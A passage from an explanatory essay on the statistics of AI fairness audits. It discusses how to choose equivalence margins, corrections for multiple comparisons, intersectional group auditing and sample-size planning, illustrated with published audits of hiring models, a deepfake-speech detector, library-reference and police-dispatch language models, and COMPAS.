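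*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) applies thresholds in a separate step after the estimate. Its procedure uses the measured gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a stated limit, the width of the interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It then recommends fixing the model, collecting more data, monitoring or doing nothing. In 38 audits of standard datasets, a rule based on the gap alone recommended a fix 32 times. The full procedure recommended a fix eight times, and more data in 20 of the other 24 cases.

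Nobody knows which of those 24 fixes were needed. In simulations, where the truth was known, the procedure cut false alarms from 37% to 4% and missed biases from 16% to 5%. It did worst when serious bias was very rare. In those cases, the version with calibrated thresholds had a loss 54% higher than that of the best possible rule, because it waited too long for evidence.

The reply is stronger against those who say that no disparity is negligible. No study can show a disparity of exactly zero, so a regulator that demanded one would approve nothing, including the human recruiters the model might replace. These critics can answer that they want developers to fix every known disparity they can afford to fix, which doesn't require proof of zero. That rule is workable, but it still sets a threshold, based on the cost of the fix instead of the size of the disparity.

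The reply doesn't answer those who reject equality as the target, because they don't object to yes-or-no decisions. A regulator that wanted models to favor disadvantaged applicants by 2 to 8 points could test for that range, just as another regulator could test for a difference between −5 and +5. A model that favored them by 6 points, measured precisely, would pass the first test and fail the second. Both regulators could use the published estimate, but a certificate of equal treatment would be useful only to the one that wanted equality.

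## Where the margin comes from

The smaller hiring study gave a 90% interval from −1.3 to +5.3 percentage points, so the same model, on the same data, fails an equivalence test with a margin of 5 and passes one with a margin of 6. Anyone relying on the verdict needs to know why the evaluator chose that margin, and published studies often don't explain it. Marshall, Occhipinti and Loxton (2023), in *Tipping the analytical scales, investigating the use of frequentist equivalence analyses*, reviewed 122 psychology studies that used equivalence or non-inferiority tests. In *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025) report that only 23 of those studies justified their margin. They suspect that some researchers turned to equivalence testing only after an ordinary test had found nothing significant.

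### Harm to the people affected

The best basis for a margin is the smallest disparity that would matter to someone, which statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) describes several ways to set it.

One way to set a margin is to ask people how large a change they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that when patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a 100 mm line, they start to say they feel "slightly better" once the mark moves by about 9 mm. That is close to the 1-point margin on a 10-point scale that Young and Matthews used for models' pain ratings. But those patients were describing changes in their own pain, whereas a model's rating matters because of the treatment that follows. If a hospital gave strong opioids only at a rating of 7 or above, a gap of half a point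 could change the treatment of many patients rated near 7.

People don't notice every disparity that harms them. An applicant whose chance of an interview is 25% instead of 30% has no way to see the difference. For hidden losses like this, comparing costs and benefits is a better way to set the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of a $20-a-year program to prevent eye irritation. If people would pay $40 to avoid a day of irritation, the program must prevent at least half a day per person each year to be worth its cost, so half a day is the smallest effect of interest. An evaluator could similarly weigh the cost of reducing a disparity against the harm of leaving it in place. In an AI audit, though, the developer pays for the fix and the applicants bear the harm, so the developer has a reason to estimate the harm as small.

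### A regulator's tolerance

Using a regulator's limit as the margin prevents the firm being tested from choosing its own threshold and lets readers compare firms. But the regulator set the limit with a particular harm in mind. The FDA's range of 80% to 125% suits medicines for which a difference of that size in blood levels rarely affects the patient. The agency uses a narrower range for drugs such as warfarin, where a small change can cause bleeding or a clot.

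Evaluators who borrow a limit from another field lose the link between the margin and harm. Half the insurers in Huang and Hooker's audit passed under the 0.80 ratio from employment law, but none passed under Colorado's 5% tolerance, which was meant for insurance prices.

### Published effects

Researchers can also base the margin on an effect measured in earlier research. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, a study of the brain's response to heartbeats, uses a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, the lower end of the lowest confidence interval in an earlier meta-analysis. Some hiring audits of AI models also use published effects.

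If the margin is based on a published effect, a pass shows that the model's disparity is smaller than that effect. For example, if a study found that human recruiters favored men by 10 points, a model that favored men by 6 could pass with enough data. The evaluator could fairly say that the model is less biased than the recruiters, but not that it treats men and women alike. Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and a small study usually reaches significance only when it overestimates the effect. A margin based on them will therefore tend to be too wide.

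Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" method sets the margin at the effect that an earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting, so it needs only that study's sample size. Simonsohn devised it for replications, to check whether the original study could have detected the effect it reported. For selection rates near 30%, the margin is about 3 percentage points if the earlier audit had 1,000 applicants per group, but about 10 if it had 100. A developer could therefore get a wider margin by citing a smaller audit. As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* acknowledges, ruling out an effect of this size doesn't show that the true effect is too small to matter.

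### Conventions

When researchers have no substantive basis for choosing a margin, they often use a standard effect size. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, reports finding no clear substantive basis and uses a Cohen's d of 0.10, which is a gap between two averages of one tenth of a standard deviation. Health researchers commonly use half a standard deviation. There is some evidence for that choice, since a 2003 review of quality-of-life studies by Geoffrey Norman and colleagues found that the smallest changes patients noticed were often about that large. That finding doesn't help determine how large a gap in a hiring model's scores would matter.

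Suppose a model scores applicants from two groups, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer selects everyone above a cut-off. The table shows the lower-scoring group's selection rate divided by the higher-scoring group's.

| Gap in average score | Cut-off selects 50% of the higher group | Selects 10% | Selects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
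| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

When an employer takes only the top tenth of the higher-scoring group, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which is "small" by Jacob Cohen's widely used benchmarks, reduces the other group's selection rate by almost a third. At the same cutoff, a model could pass with a margin of half a standard deviation even though it selects one group at less than half the rate of the other. An evaluator can't judge a gap in scores without knowing how the employer will use the scores.

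### A deepfake detector with a 2-point margin

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, July 2026) tests a detector of AI-generated speech that phone companies could use to monitor calls. Three of the four authors work for Resemble AI, which sells the detector, and the fourth works for Deutsche Telekom. They collected 5,120 recordings of US English speakers reading 640 sentences, half everyday business messages and half scams, and used voice-cloning software to make the same number of fakes. The detector labeled 98.3% of the 10,240 clips correctly.

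Two groups counted as equivalent if the 99% interval for their difference in accuracy lay within 2 points of zero, which is stricter than using the usual 90% interval. Every comparison passed. Accuracy on business messages and scams differed by at most 0.3 points, and none of those differences was significant. The results for speakers were less even. The table's error rates and ratios are calculated from the published accuracies.

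| Groups compared | Accuracy | Gap in points (99% interval) | Error rates | Ratio of error rates (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 97.9%, 98.7% | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.1) | 2.1%, 1.3% | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.4) |
| West, east of the Mississippi | 97.7%, 98.7% | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | 2.3%, 1.3% | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.6) |
| Aged 40 and over, under 40 | 98.0%, 98.5% | −0.4 (−1.1 to +0.2) | 2.0%, 1.5% | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) |

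The gaps for gender and region are within the margin but statistically significant at the 1% level. The 2-point margin is generous because it exceeds the detector's overall error rate of 1.7%. With this sample, the detector could have made more than twice as many errors on one gender as on the other and still passed.

The test would be even easier to pass for a more accurate detector. Suppose a detector labeled 99.5% of the clips correctly and made all its errors on women. Its error rates would be 0% for men and 1% for women, and it would pass. It would fail if the test limited the ratio of error rates instead. If that ratio had to stay between 0.80 and 1.25, none of the three comparisons in the table would pass, since all the intervals extend well beyond 1.25. None would pass with a margin of 1 point in accuracy either.

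### Sampling noise and drug trials as reasons for the margin

Müller and colleagues defend their margin in two ways. First, they took clips of a single kind, such as real recordings of business messages, and split them at random into halves of 1,280. For real speech, the 99% intervals reached as far as 2.7 points from zero, even though the halves differed only by chance. They conclude that 2 points is a demanding standard, close to the limit of what sampling noise allows.

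1,280 real clips per group are too few to confirm a gap below 2 points. The number of clips affects sampling noise but not the harm of a false alarm. With four times as many clips, the noise would be half as large and 2 points would look generous by the same reasoning, but callers would face the same errors.

Their second defense is that 2 points is tighter than the margins in three large medical trials. AMPLIFY, which tested a treatment for blood clots, used a margin of 3.5 points. CAP-IT, on antibiotics for children with pneumonia, used 8, and the HIV trial SECOND-LINE used 12. These margins are hard to compare without knowing how common the outcome was in each trial. In CAP-IT, about one child in eight needed another course of antibiotics, so the margin was roughly two-thirds of that rate. The detector's margin is about 1.2 times its error rate, so it is looser than CAP-IT's in relative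 terms.

In AMPLIFY, fewer than 3% of patients had another clot or died of one, so a 3.5-point margin would have been a weak requirement on its own. The trial therefore also required the 95% interval for the ratio of the two risks to stay below 1.80. The same kind of interval for the detector's error rates reaches about 2.2 for gender and 2.4 for region, so the detector would have failed that requirement on both.

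Patients in these trials could also gain something in exchange for a slightly worse result, such as a shorter course of antibiotics or a tablet instead of an injection. Men get no such benefit when the detector misjudges their voices more often than women's.

### From "within 2 points" to "does not favor or penalize"

Müller and colleagues conclude that the detector "does not favor or penalize any demographic group". Their results support only the narrower claim that its overall accuracy differs by less than 2 points between the groups they compared. Within that limit, the detector was significantly more accurate for women and for speakers from the east.

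They also say the detector is equally likely to identify men's and women's real speech correctly. But they publish accuracy by gender only for real and fake clips combined. The figure for real speech matters most to callers, because nearly nine in ten of the detector's errors were real recordings it labeled fake.

If errors were split between real and fake clips in the same proportion for men and women, the published totals suggest that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 3.6% of men's real recordings and 2.3% of women's. The 99% interval for that gap would run from about 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, which includes the 2-point margin, so the verdict would be insufficient information. All these intervals treat clips as independent, but many clips share a speaker, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

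Whether such a gap matters depends on what the phone company does after an alert. On these estimates, a million genuine calls from men would produce about 14,000 more false alerts than a million from women. The company might reasonably tolerate that gap if an alert only puts a warning on the other person's screen. The same gap is much more serious if an alert cuts off the call or blocks a bank transfer, so the two uses need different margins for accuracy.

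### Margins taken from the data

Lakens recommends fixing the margin in advance. An evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can always get a pass by setting it just beyond the ends of the confidence interval, so the test's 5% error rate no longer applies.

A study's results can also influence the choice of margin less directly. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how far ten models' answers departed from experts' reference answers. Eight models scored between 78% and 81% of the maximum deviation, while the other two did much better, at 47% and 49%. All 28 pairs among the eight models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3.

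Aledhari and colleagues call the 5-point margin pre-specified but justify it with a result from the same study. They argue that 5 points is negligible compared with the lead of the two better models, which they put at 30 to 48 points across subject areas, though it was 19 points in one area. But a difference can matter even if it is much smaller than another. By their logic, a 5-point gap between men and women would become negligible in any audit that also found a 40-point gap between ethnic groups.

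A margin taken from the data can be useful if the evaluator describes it correctly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied how the scores of research proposals change when a newer version of a language model takes over the scoring. In one experiment, they gave the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether their scores would move closer together. The gap narrowed by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They then calculated the smallest margin with which an equivalence test would pass, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. It was 0.143.

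Zhang and Yang call this figure an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. They don't call it equivalence, because nobody had argued beforehand that an effect below 0.143 was too small to matter. For another experiment, with 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427, and they say in the appendix that readers should treat the result as inconclusive. In the main text they still call it "null", so the caution is easy to miss.

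An exclusion bound keeps its error rate even though it is calculated from the data. If many studies calculated a bound this way, the true effect would lie beyond it in at most 5% of them. The evaluator gives up only the claim that the remaining effect is negligible. If the deepfake results were reported this way, using the study's own 99% intervals, they would rule out accuracy gaps larger than about 1.4 points for gender and 1.7 points for region. A buyer would learn more from these bounds than from the statement that both gaps are within 2 points.

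### How verdicts change with the margin

Even an evaluator who sets the margin properly can show what the result would be under a different one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, September 2026) does this for a survey experiment. In it, 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between two descriptions of AI hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants and differed in features such as a right of appeal or an independent bias audit.

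The researchers tested whether applicants value these features more as the system makes more mistakes. For each feature, they measured how much it raised the probability of choosing a system, and how much that effect changed between error rates of 10% and 30%. They registered a margin of 5 percentage points before examining the data and described it as a substantive judgment. They then repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points.

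| Feature | Change in its effect, in points (90% interval) | Margin of 3 | Margin of 5 | Margin of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.2) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Option of a human from the start | +0.5 (−1.6 to +2.6) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Explanation of the decision | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) | Just misses | Pass | Pass |
| Independent bias audit | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.2) | Just misses | Pass | Pass |
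| Human involvement in the decision | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) | Not shown | Not shown | Pass |

The conclusion about appeals is the most secure because it holds under all three margins. The conclusion about bias audits is weaker than its pass at the 5-point margin suggests. An audit raised the probability of choosing a system by 7 points on average, so the margin was almost three-quarters of the effect. The interval is also consistent with the value of an audit rising by 3 points, about half its value at the lowest error rate. For human involvement, which had a 27-point effect, the same margin was less than a fifth of the effect.

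The result for human involvement also depends on the scale. Its advantage fell from 28.5 points at a 10% error rate to 23.9 at 30%, a statistically significant change. Measured in odds, the change was not significant (p = 0.21). The published averages imply that human involvement multiplied the odds of choosing a system by nearly the same factor at both error rates, about 3.4 at 10% and 3.1 at 30%. Wang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that human involvement loses value as errors rise. An evaluator who had registered only one of the two scales would have had no reason for this caution.

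### What a defensible margin must state

Two careful evaluators may choose different margins for the same system. Tomek and colleagues don't see this as a flaw, because an evaluator who states and justifies a margin gives others something to examine. To examine it, readers need to know what the margin measures, on what scale, what harm it is meant to rule out, and who chose it and when.

The deepfake detector should be measured by the share of genuine calls it flags as fake, because that is the error that harms callers. The margin should be expressed as a ratio as well as a difference, since these errors are rare. The statement of harm should cover what happens to a flagged caller, and a phone company that later starts cutting off calls instead of showing warnings would need a new margin. Resemble AI shouldn't choose the margin alone, because it profits if the detector passes. A regulator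 would be a better choice, or the phone company after consulting its customers. Whoever chooses the margin should publish it, with a date, before anyone runs the test.

The hardest part of justifying a margin is usually establishing what harm a disparity of that size would cause. An evaluator who can't explain why a 2-point disparity wouldn't harm people can still publish the interval and the exclusion bound, but shouldn't call the groups equivalent.

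## How many comparisons are made

A margin sets how large one disparity may be, but few audits measure only one. Dividing people by sex, six ethnic groups and three age bands gives 36 groups, and an evaluator who tests each of them in several models can have hundreds of results. Some of those results will be misleading by chance. How the evaluator should handle this depends on whether the claim is that a model is biased or that it treats groups alike.

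### False alarms and two corrections

When there is no disparity, a difference test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of returning a non-significant result. If an evaluator runs 36 independent tests on an unbiased model, the chance that all of them are non-significant is 0.95³⁶, or 16%. That leaves an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, and the expected number of false alarms is 1.8.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, only a p-value below 0.0014 counts as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged results that are false alarms. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests.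 The evaluator then flags the last result whose p-value is at or below its threshold, along with every result before it.

Here is an invented example with five groups:

| Group | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| B | 0.015 | 0.02 | Flag | Flag | – |
| C | 0.028 | 0.03 | Flag | Flag | – |
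| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | Flag | – | – |
| E | 0.600 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

Readers can sometimes check a correction for multiple comparisons themselves. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether a language model trained on hospital notes predicts different words for patients of different races and sexes. Soetan reports that all 17 significant findings survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, but elsewhere counts 32 significant findings. Two of the listed p-values are 0.050, which could survive only if practically every test was significant. Comparing the words Soetan names across seven groups would take about 60 tests, and with that many tests only four or five of the 17 findings would survive.

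### What a correction costs

Both corrections reduce false alarms but make a real disparity easier to miss. With 36 tests, Bonferroni raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to about 3.2 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect from about 2.8 to about 4.0 standard errors.

In the smaller hiring study, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 5.7 to 8.2 percentage points. The study's chance of finding a true disparity of 5.7 points would fall from 80% to about 35%, and the evaluator would need roughly twice as many applications to get back to 80%.

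A model can pass a test of "no significant difference after Bonferroni correction" more easily than one of "no significant difference", although the corrected version sounds more careful. A developer could make the corrected test even easier to pass by adding comparisons that nobody was worried about. NPL did not correct for multiple comparisons in its facial recognition tests, which made a false alarm more likely and a wrongful pass less likely.

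### Two audits of library services

Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, had six models answer emails asking university librarians about a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name or a city's population. The sender's name suggested a sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups, and a final line gave the sender's role, such as undergraduate or staff. Most models wrote 2,500 replies each. The researchers then used three kinds of classifier to predict each characteristic from either the content words or the function words in the replies.

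That makes 36 tests per characteristic. The researchers give this number but divide 5% by 18, the number of tests for one type of word, so their threshold is 0.0028 instead of 0.0014. These are the results for content words:

| Sender's characteristic | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy above chance, in points | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 16.7% | −1.0 to +2.3 | 1 of 18 |
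| Sex | 50% | −0.4 to +5.0 | 1 of 18 |
| Role | 16.7% | +4.6 to +37.7 | 17 of 18 |

The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of differentiation by race or ethnicity, and only minor evidence of stereotyping of women in one model, Llama-3.1. They saw the differences by role as appropriate professional adjustment. Those differences show that the method can detect responses to a strong cue, but the emails stated the role outright and only hinted at sex and race.

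The only significant result for race also came from Llama-3.1, where a classifier beat chance by 1.9 points. The researchers discounted it as modest, so their conclusion depends on a judgment about the size of the effect as well as on the significance test.

The result for sex suggests that the tests could miss quite large differences. Llama-3.1 used the word "dear" in 66.2% of its replies to women and 48.4% of its replies to men. Guessing "woman" whenever a reply contained "dear", and "man" otherwise, would have been right about 59% of the time. The best of the three content-word classifiers was right only 55% of the time, and the other two didn't do significantly better than chance.

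In their 2026 audit of three open models, Wang and colleagues added public libraries, where patrons asked for help with tasks such as uploading a résumé. They ran nine tests for each characteristic in each setting, again 36 in all, with a significance threshold of 0.0056. None of the 18 tests for race or ethnicity was significant, although one classifier beat chance by 3.1 points on Ministral's replies. Two of the 18 tests for sex were significant, both for Llama-3.1 in university libraries, again because of the word "dear".

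The university replies have the same average lengths and confidence intervals in both papers, so they seem to be the same replies. The later paper therefore probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. The later analysis used 50 words instead of up to 120, and Llama-3.1's result for race was no longer significant.

The correction made differences especially hard to detect here because each test compared only five accuracy figures, one per run, with chance. With five figures, the average must exceed chance by 2.8 standard errors to be significant without a correction, and by 5.4 with the 2026 threshold. If the classifiers' guesses were independent, the standard error for sex would be about 1 point, and a test at that threshold would detect a true margin of 5 points only about half the time. The audits are decent evidence that these models don't write to different groups in obviously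 different ways, but they can't rule out differences like the one in Llama-3.1's greetings.

### Police dispatch: 330 comparisons

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, made far more comparisons. Eleven models read transcripts of emergency calls and assigned each one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialist response. The calls came in 15 pairs, and the two calls in each pair differed in one detail: signs that a person was Muslim, whether a person was a man or a woman, or a description of the suspect as a Black man. Each pair had English and Mandarin versions, making 330 combinations of model, pair and language. Each model answered each version of a call 30 times, for a total of 19,800 answers.

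The researchers tested every combination at the 5% level and describe no correction for the number of tests. If the models had no bias and the tests were independent, about 16 combinations would still be significant. (The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because in some combinations the answers hardly varied.)

The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.74 standard deviations in any one combination. A Bonferroni correction for 330 tests would raise the shift detectable at that rate to about 1.3 standard deviations, and some of the shifts they highlight would no longer be significant. In one call, a man follows the caller home at night. MiniMax M2.5 gave the English version a priority about half a level lower when the caller described him as Black. The p-value is about 0.005, above the corrected threshold of 0.00015. An audit using this correction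 would report no significant difference for this model and call, although the best estimate would still be about half a level.

The largest shifts would remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 1.7 levels in English and 2.0 in Mandarin when the transcript suggested he was Muslim. All 34 shifts of at least half a level came from the nine pairs of calls in which the right priority was unclear. In the other six pairs, which described violence in progress, the average size of the shift was 0.015 levels.

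Pooling the results would have reduced the number of tests but hidden some of the bias. Across all models, signs that a person was Muslim raised the priority of an English call about an abandoned bag by 0.39 levels and lowered the priority of the monument call by 0.23. Averaging the two calls would cancel most of both effects.

### All groups alike, or some of them

Whether equivalence tests need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that *all* groups are alike, every test must pass, and no correction is needed. When one group's disparity is as large as the margin, the claim can be wrongly accepted only if that group's test passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The two halves of TOST need no correction for the same reason. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*,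 credit the proof to Berger. Drug regulators use this rule when a generic medicine must match the original on several measures, such as total absorption and peak concentration.

Requiring every test to pass lowers power. If six independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing when there is no disparity, all six pass only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the time. For an 80% chance that all six pass, each test would need about a 96% chance of passing.

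The rule is also stricter than necessary. Suppose one of the six groups has a disparity exactly at the margin and the others have none. The chance of wrongly passing all six is then 5% × 0.8⁵, or 1.6%. Boulaguiem and colleagues raise the significance level of each test until the overall risk is back at 5%, accounting for correlation between the outcomes. This makes each test easier to pass, whereas a Bonferroni correction would make it harder.

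The evaluator does need a correction to say that *particular* groups are alike. If 36 groups all had disparities exactly at the margin, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one group wrongly passed would be 84%. *An equivalence test between features lists, based on the Sorensen–Dice index*, a genetics paper, uses Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For very large numbers of comparisons, the paper suggests limiting the false discovery rate instead.

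In the study of response drift by Aledhari and colleagues, the claim that all 28 pairs of models are alike to within 5 points needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but a claim about the particular 24 pairs that passed at 3 points would need one.

### The gap between the best and worst group

Many audits summarize their results by the gap between the highest and lowest group, which is how Fairlearn defines a difference. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that chance inflates this figure. Suppose a model treats six groups exactly alike, and each group's measured rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest rates. The average would be 2.3 points with two groups and 6.5 with twelve.

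Small groups make this worse because their rates are the least certain. In the Adult Income dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, some combinations of race and sex have fewer than 50 people. An evaluator could leave small groups out, as New York's Local Law 144 allows for those under 2% of the data, but then nobody would check how the model treats them.

Lum and colleagues prefer to measure the spread by the variance between groups, because the effect of chance on it is easy to calculate:

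expected variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the six-group example, the true variance is 0, but the measured variance averages 2², or 4. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the excess. Estimating uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the same data, adds random variation a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second term in that case. On the Adult Income data, the measures indicated significant differences between groups before the correction but not after it.

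A non-significant result doesn't show that the model treated the groups alike. A single measure of spread can be small even when one group is treated badly, if the many others fare equally well. Boulaguiem and colleagues make the same objection to overall measures of equivalence.

Chance also inflates the average size of the shifts in the police audit, because the average ignores direction and random shifts up and down don't cancel. Part of the 0.207-level average that Guey and colleagues report for the ambiguous calls may therefore be noise, but noise can't plausibly explain shifts of one or two whole levels.

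### Groups formed by combining characteristics

Testing sex and race separately reduces the number of comparisons, but it can miss a disparity that affects only certain combinations. Suppose a model selects 40% of Black men and White women but only 20% of Black women and White men, and the four groups are the same size. The overall selection rate is then 30% for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants alike, so neither test shows a disparity. The 2026 library audit tested sex and race separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't detect this kind of bias. With 41 or 42 emails per combination in each run, they had too little data to test the combinations properly.

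Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method for auditing many groups at once, including ones that overlap. They define a group's disparity as its average result minus a target, usually the average for everyone. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
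2. Calculate how far each group's disparity in the new sample is from its original value, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these deviations.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded deviations fall below.

That value sets the width of the bounds for every group. Because it comes from the largest deviation across all groups, there is about a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at once. A reader can therefore pick the worst-looking group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, so it is less conservative than Bonferroni.

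Cherian and Candès distinguish between *certifying* groups, which means stating that their disparities are within a tolerance, and *flagging* them, which means stating that their disparities exceed a tolerance. For certification, their method limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate. For flagging, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which permits a limited share of false flags, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. If a group is neither certified nor flagged, the audit should report insufficient information for that group.

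They tried both on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with dozens of groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups in which the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk was more than 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group aged under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

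Certification needs much more data. In one simulation, the method certified only 15% of the groups that met the standard when the auditor had 100 observations, and 71% with 1,600. In another, with 1,275 overlapping groups, it certified 6% of the groups that met the standard, even with 1,600 observations.

### A faster method with a weaker certificate

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the repeated sampling with a direct calculation. This measures how much the observations must be reweighted to give a particular disparity, and the confidence interval contains the disparities that need little reweighting. For ten groups and 4,000 observations, 2,000 simulated audits took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and about two seconds with the fastest version of the new method. For a single group, the new 95% intervals contained the true value about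 95% of the time, compared with about 90% for the bootstrap. But with ten groups and 2,000 observations, the fastest version did slightly worse than the bootstrap (91% versus 93%). The comparison used Cherian and Candès's basic bootstrap, without the scaling they recommend for small groups.

The new method can flag groups whose disparities fall outside a chosen range. But its certificate is much weaker than Cherian and Candès's, because Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair when the test does not reject a disparity of zero. As with the first view, a model with a real disparity is therefore more likely to pass when there is less data.

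Their own COMPAS results show the problem. Among people rated high-risk, they compared the share who went on to reoffend in various groups of Black defendants with the share among White defendants. The largest gap was for Black women over 45, whose share was 14 points lower, which suggests that a high-risk rating was wrong more often for them than for White defendants. The 95% interval runs from 31 points lower to 4 points higher. Because the interval contains zero, this group would pass under the rule for certification, even though the data are compatible with a gap of 30 points.

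Even that interval is probably too narrow for an audit of many groups. Tang and colleagues call their intervals simultaneous, but their 95% intervals are about 1.2 times as wide as their 90% intervals. That is the usual ratio for a single comparison, and it would be closer to 1.1 for intervals that covered 12 groups at once.

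## How much data is needed, and what counts as one observation

An evaluator can usually work out before running an audit whether there will be enough data to support a parity claim. The evaluator first decides how precise the result must be, by choosing the margin for an equivalence test or the maximum interval width for a report without a pass mark. That choice determines how many cases are needed if the cases are independent, but in AI evaluations they often aren't.

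### From a margin to a sample size

Suppose that a model selects people from two equally large groups at the same true rate, p. To pass an equivalence test with margin m, the evaluator needs about this many people in each group:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β/2)² / m²

For a test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645. The risk of failing a model that should pass, β, is 20% when the power is 80%. Chance can push the measured gap too far in either direction, so the formula assigns half of that risk to each direction. That makes z_β/2 equal to 1.282, the value a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time.

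With a selection rate of 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the calculation is

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,710

| Margin | Per group, if there is no true gap | Per group, if the true gap is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 1,710 | 4,950 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 30,900 |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample needed. A small true gap also increases it, because the measured gap can vary less before it gets too close to the margin. In the right-hand column, the measured gap is likely to get too close only to the nearer end of the margin, so the calculation replaces m with the remaining distance, m/2, and 1.282 with 0.842. The sample needed grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin, so assuming no gap is the most optimistic way to plan.

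With 1,000 applicants per group, the smaller hiring study would have had only about a 57% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even if the model had treated men and women identically. If the true gap had been 2 points, the chance would have been about 40%. The study's failure to pass is therefore weak evidence about how the model treats men and women.

An evaluator who plans to publish only an interval can use a simpler formula. A 95% interval that extends w on either side of the estimate needs n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96/w)² people per group. At a rate of 50%, this is about 770 people per group for an interval of ±5 percentage points and 4,800 for ±2 points.

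If the margin is fixed, both formulas give smaller sample sizes for rarer outcomes, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero. For a rate of 2% and a 5-point margin, the first formula gives only 134 people per group, but that margin would allow one group a rate of 2% and the other nearly 7%. If the margin is instead a fifth of the rate, the evaluator needs about 430 people per group at a rate of 50%, 21,000 at 2% and 428,000 at 0.1%.

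### When nothing goes wrong in the sample

An evaluator may see no cases of a very rare outcome. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so rates up to roughly 3/n remain plausible. If a fraud detector wrongly flags none of 300 honest customers in each of two groups, its true rate of false flags could still be 1% in either group.

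The gap between the groups could also be as large as 1 percentage point, since one rate might be 1% and the other close to zero. The ratio of the two rates could be any size. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would have to test about 30,000 people in each group and find no cases.

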